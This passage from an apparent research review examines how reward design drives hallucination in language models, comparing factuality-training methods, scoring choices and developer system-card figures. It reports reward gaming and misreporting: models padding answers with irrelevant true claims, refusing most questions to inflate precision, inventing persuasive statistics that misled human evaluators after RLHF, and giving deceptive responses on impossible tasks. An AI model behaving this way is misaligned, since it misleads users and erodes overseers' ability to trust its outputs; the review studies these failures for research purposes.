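Better fact-checking would not remove the incentive and could strengthen it. Suppose one answer is the earlier draft biography of Ilse Varnholt, with four true claims and two false ones, and another makes 13 true claims about mosses in general. Suppose also that the relevance judge prefers only the biography.

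| Fact checker | Biography of Varnholt | General facts about mosses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both false claims | 6/7 + 0.1 = 0.96 | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| Makes no mistakes | 4/7 + 0.1 = 0.67 | 13/14 = 0.93 |

The biography scores higher only when the checker makes mistakes. An accurate checker lowers the score of a risky attempt at the question but not the score of safe, irrelevant facts. With accurate checking, the biography would score higher only if the relevance term were worth more than 0.36.

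A developer could instead give credit only to claims that are both supported and relevant, as Amatya and colleagues propose for future work. The moss answer would then score zero. But this requires a more reliable relevance judge than the study's filter, which often removed relevant claims, according to the human audit.

The evidence that training increased this behaviour is weaker than the evidence that the reward allows it. Among the methods that gave long answers, the share ranged from 36% for FactGRPO to 46%. On biographies, the filter removed 1.4 of the untrained model's 12.0 supported claims and 1.1 of FactGRPO's 10.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the removed share rose from 20% for the untrained model to 25% for FactGRPO, which may indicate a slight shift. The full-length runs by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues provide better evidence, because answers became less useful when the reward had no relevance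 term.

Shorter answers can also raise a score without any false claim being counted as true. FAITH's supervised stage trains on short answer keys, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Reinforcement learning left the length at 3 words because a one-word answer that matches the key already earns full credit. FAITH therefore looks good on a test that measures only precision.

Refusals raised KnowRL's score in the same way. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the starting model refused 10.2% and answered nine of the other 449 correctly, while the released KnowRL model refused 93.0% and answered two of the other 35 correctly. Because the metric excludes refused questions, accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, and it would have risen by the same amount with a perfect grader. FLAME's accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions also rose, from 18.1% to 21.5%, even though it answered two fewer questions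 correctly than the untrained model.

### How scoring choices changed the results

Amatya and colleagues also scored identical responses in several ways. Most of the resulting changes were larger than the differences between the methods.

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points for models that give long answers |
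| Remove off-topic claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's biography F1 falls from 44.2% to 33.1% |
| Replace GPT-4o with another language model, gpt-oss-120b | Up to a third of TruthfulQA grades change |
| Exclude responses without claims, instead of scoring them zero | FAITH's Alpaca-Fact precision rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |

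For comparison, FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO all finished within 1.3 points of the untrained model's biography precision before filtering.

A scoring choice that moves every model by the same amount doesn't affect which method looks best. For example, the second language model gave higher scores on TruthfulQA, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the other methods. Changing K hardly affected the order of the methods. It mattered mainly because it determined whether FactGRPO's small gain was significant.

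The choice of evidence changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO had slightly lower biography precision than the untrained model when claims were checked against the web, but higher precision when they were checked against Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant. This is another favourable result for FactGRPO, although Wikipedia supports far fewer claims. It suggests that the method may have had a small real benefit that did not show up in the web-based results.

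Variation between scoring runs adds further noise. When VeriScore processed the same responses twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A gain of one or two points is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers score both models together on many prompts. The large published gains exceed this noise, but they can still depend on the choice of evidence, K or judge.

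### What the original developers could reply

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five groups about mismatches between their papers and released materials, and only FAITH's developers had replied by the time of writing. The study appeared in October 2026, and none of the groups seems to have published a response yet. The groups could fairly make several replies based on their papers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues have the strongest case. They trained all of the model's weights for roughly 3,700 steps on 40 specialised processors, while the reproduction trained a small adapter for 400 steps. They had also seen off-topic answers in early training, and their relevance term reduced the problem in the full runs. Amatya and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the term, but their run had barely raised the reward. They acknowledge that the run used a tenth of the training budget and does not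 settle what the full method can do.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also reject F1 with a fixed K because they consider K a partly arbitrary estimate of how much a good answer should contain. They report the number of supported claims instead. That number also fell in the reproduction, so the result is unfavorable even by their preferred measure.

FLAME's developers could object that the shared test broke their central rule, which is to train a model on its own answers. Amatya and colleagues instead trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers reused from Llama 2 70B. In a pilot experiment with a smaller Llama 2 model, Lin and colleagues had found that training on more accurate answers from a version with a search tool made the model less accurate. Its biography precision was 35.7% after fine-tuning on those answers and 23.5% after preference training that favoured them over its own. This is close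 to what one would expect from Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar examples, so the reused answers may have put FLAME at a disadvantage.

Huang and Chen can cite the improvement in their released model and the data missing from the retraining. KnowRL's developers can reply that reducing false answers is worthwhile even if correct answers don't increase. In a version of the paper that reports refusals openly, Ren and colleagues tested one model on 300 SimpleQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, which implies five correct answers both before and after. That is a much better trade-off than Amatya and colleagues measured in the released model.

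FAITH's developers define their task as giving short answers to factual questions, so biographies are arguably an unfair test. Amatya and colleagues counter that the paper presents FAITH as a general factuality method. The objection to using biographies is partly valid for the long-answer results, but it doesn't explain the missing refusals, because refusing unknown questions is one of FAITH's stated aims. The omitted correction stage doesn't explain much of the shortfall either, since it added only about half a point of average precision in the published results for the same base model.

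Other limits affect every method. Amatya and colleagues trained each one only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They used a single 8-billion-parameter model for the shared comparison, and training with adapters may limit how much a method can change it. A method could therefore have a modest real gain even if its result wasn't significant. The reward scores also suggest that training was incomplete. Of the four methods with comparable scores, only FactAlign and FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the untrained model on their own reward, and FactGRPO did so only because the other models' answers lacked its required format.

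The five methods did not include Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model or the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, so the study did not test whether controlling a judge's errors on unfamiliar claims improves training. FAITH comes closest because its reward model is trained on labelled answers from the base model itself, much like Kang and colleagues' reward model. But Amatya and colleagues did not measure the errors of FAITH's reward model on unfamiliar questions or compare it with one trained on another model's answers.

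## What preference-trained and released models show

The last two sections covered attempts to make models more factual. Most models people use also learned from other rewards, such as predicted human preferences or a check on the final answer to a problem. These models show the effects of ordinary training, but their developers change many things at once and disclose little about the rewards. This makes the cause of a rise in hallucination harder to identify than in a controlled experiment.

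### A reward model that never saw the story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward imitates people's judgments. One task used questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A model built on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other task, a coding model of similar size wrote programs.

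The question-answering policy was trained against one of two reward models. The task-specific model predicted people's verdicts on answers and their arguments. The general model predicted the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The 35 people who judged answers had the passage and three minutes per answer. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The false-acceptance rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

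| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | False acceptances before (%) | False acceptances after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

People approved of more answers after training, though accuracy barely changed. If the evaluators in the first row had scored claims under the +2 and −3 scheme, a false claim would have averaged about −1 point before training and +0.25 points afterwards.

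The question-answering model invented evidence before and after training, but evaluators found the evidence it invented after training more convincing. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. They conclude that the imperfect reward taught the model to exploit people's weaknesses.

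The reward models did not have the passage they needed to judge the answers. Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the reward models' inputs as the question or prompt and the responses. This list is not conclusive, because it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it. But critics who re-ran the published code confirmed that neither reward model received the passage during reinforcement learning. Wen's group replied that they had deliberately withheld it from the task-specific model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

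The task-specific reward model therefore fits the definition of reward-model hallucination. It was trained on correctness labels, but without the story it could score an answer only by how convincing the argument sounded. The general reward model also lacked the story, and its labels recorded preference rather than truth. The human evaluators had the story but little time to read it, so their mistakes had a different cause.

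### What changed when critics restored the text

The critics also found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so in most cases the policy could not have worked out the right answer. Their re-run policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. This resembles the blind guess that Kang and colleagues describe, except that these policies also argued persuasively for their answers.

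They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the judge the full stories. They switched to a model that could read longer texts and prompted it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose along with the proxy reward, whereas it had fallen slightly when they re-ran the original set-up.

A further run kept the new model and prompts but removed the text again. Accuracy didn't fall during training, but it ended much lower than with the full stories. Removing the text therefore prevented much of the policy's improvement, but wasn't enough on its own to make training harmful. Kang and colleagues' standard reward model similarly weakened factuality training without reversing it. The critics restored the stories to the policy and the judge together, so we can't tell from their runs how much of the lost improvement came from the judge.

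The critique is limited because the critics repeated only one of the three set-ups, had a small computing budget and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

Wen's group defends truncation as common in widely used training software, but the paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning that the policy received only a fragment of each story. The truncation weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary preference training, but it makes the question-answering experiment more relevant to reward-model hallucinations. A policy and a reward model that both lack the full text of a story are in much the same position as two models that both lack information about Ilse Varnholt.

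### Rewards that check only the final answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding only the final answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with six ordinary ones, in pairs. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the work as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. The reasoning models did worse on all three of its tests.

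The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of truthful or correct answers. In HaluEval-QA, a model chooses which of two answers is correct, and HalluQA is a Chinese test similar to TruthfulQA. The OpenAI models were not among the 12. The last row gives the scores for Li and Ng's own remedy.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
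| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, stepwise training | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 |

The comparison is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it appears, because in four of the six pairs the reasoning model learned by imitating text written by DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, beat GPT-4o on all three tests. The HaluEval-QA scores also look odd. Guessing between two answers should give about 50%, so a score of 14.6% suggests that many responses ended without a usable answer, which is a different failure from stating a falsehood.

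Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. They suggest that the cause is rewarding only the final answer. For example, if a question asks for Varnholt's nationality, a response that invents a post in Copenhagen and correctly concludes that she was Danish earns the full reward, so training reinforces the invention along with the answer. This is a gap in what the reward covers rather than a reward-model hallucination, because the judge grades the answer correctly and does not check the reasoning.

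Their theory gives three reasons why such training might go wrong. First, the learning signal is erratic when right answers are rare. If the policy is right 1% of the time, the variance of the simple update they analyse is 99 times the square of its mean. Second, the policy has to keep its output varied to find right answers, which also allows it to make things up. Third, a policy that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward and so has nothing to learn from. Only the need for variety directly explains why errors might increase, while the other two reasons explain why training might fail to remove them. A simpler explanation is that the reward encourages guessing. It gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance, as with the two-valued reward that Wei and colleagues tested.

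Li and Ng's remedy checks each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The method adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. It also makes contradicted sentences less probable even in responses that score above their group's mean, and supported sentences more probable even in responses that score below it.

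The training data consisted of 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Besides the gains in the table, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. The untrained model is a weak comparison, but the method also beat training on the same data with final-answer rewards alone, on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. It also beat a version that added the sentence scores to the reward without changing the direction of individual updates. The method still misses some fabrications. For example, if the passages don't mention an invented university post, the sentence claiming it scores 0 and training treats it like the rest of the response.

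Final-answer rewards can also reduce hallucination. *CAFE* (2026) describes agents that search for documents before answering. Training them with such a reward cut the average hallucination rate across seven question sets from 29.9% to 17.6%, and the rate fell on every set. Adding feedback that changes as the agent improves cut the average further, to 12.6%. This result doesn't contradict Li and Ng's account of unrewarded steps, because the agents could look up what they did not know and the measure covered their answers rather than their reasoning. But it shows that the reward alone doesn't determine whether hallucination rises.

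### What developers report about released models

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in 2025, hallucinated more than its earlier models, and the company could not fully explain why. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a large reduction in hallucinations. A language model with web access extracted and checked claims from responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People who checked the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

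The next table gives the rates from the accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The GPT-5 models are gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3.

| Measure | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims (%) | 12.9 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| Responses with a major error (%) | 20.6 | 11.6 | 22.0 | 4.8 |
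| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

These rates imply that gpt-5-thinking made about 0.3 incorrect claims per response, compared with 1.1 for o3, while making only slightly fewer correct ones. The difference was much smaller on SimpleQA without web access, where gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of the questions wrongly and o3 46%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini improved more over o4-mini, mostly by abstaining. It answered 26% of the questions wrongly and 22% correctly, compared with 75% and 24% for o4-mini.

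OpenAI attributes the lower rates to training that focused on browsing effectively and answering accurately without browsing, but it does not describe the rewards. It presents the web-connected grader as an evaluation tool, not as a source of training rewards. It comes closest to addressing faulty rewards in a discussion of deception, where it writes that models may learn to "'trick' fallible graders" because success earns a high reward. OpenAI describes this as a general risk and does not identify a particular grader or connect one to the hallucination rates.

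OpenAI changed a reward to reduce one kind of fabrication. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as ones with a broken search tool or a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In tests with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. When the image was missing, the rates were 9% and 87%. This fits the view that earlier rewards had favoured making something up, but the two models differ in many other ways.

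OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in spring 2025 because of flattery rather than false facts. For GPT-5, the company scored responses for flattery and used the score as a training reward. The score on its flattery test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. The GPT-5 system card describes this remedy but doesn't explain what caused the flattery. The critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment accept that released systems have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on user feedback, which differs from the judgments of paid annotators.

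A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. These figures can't be compared with those for GPT-5, because OpenAI changes its prompts and graders and warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

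OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but it does not link those changes to the factual errors. It also says that long answers can score higher on its health tests without being more useful, because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. It deducts points for length, which lowered Astra's score on the professional version from 68.2 to 64.7. A summed factuality reward creates the same incentive to add material, but during training rather than evaluation.

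Anthropic's results also depend heavily on abstention. On a multilingual factual test, Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. A low rate of wrong answers could come from a reward for abstaining, better knowledge or both, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

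Neither of the two OpenAI cards attributes invented facts to a reward model in its account of hallucinations. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a paper from outside OpenAI, argues that confident fabrication is a structural result of preference training, because annotators favour complete, assured answers over admissions of uncertainty. One example is a chatbot that gives the exact time in Tokyo and, when challenged, says it has no access to a clock.

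The proposed mechanism is plausible because reward models have been found to prefer confident wording, and Chen, Asai and colleagues saw long answers become less factual after training on a general quality rating. But DeVilling offers no measurements, and a model could learn to make up a likely-sounding time from pretraining alone. A developer could test the claim by comparing how often the same model invents such details before and after preference training, and by publishing the scores its reward model gave to the inventions and to honest refusals.
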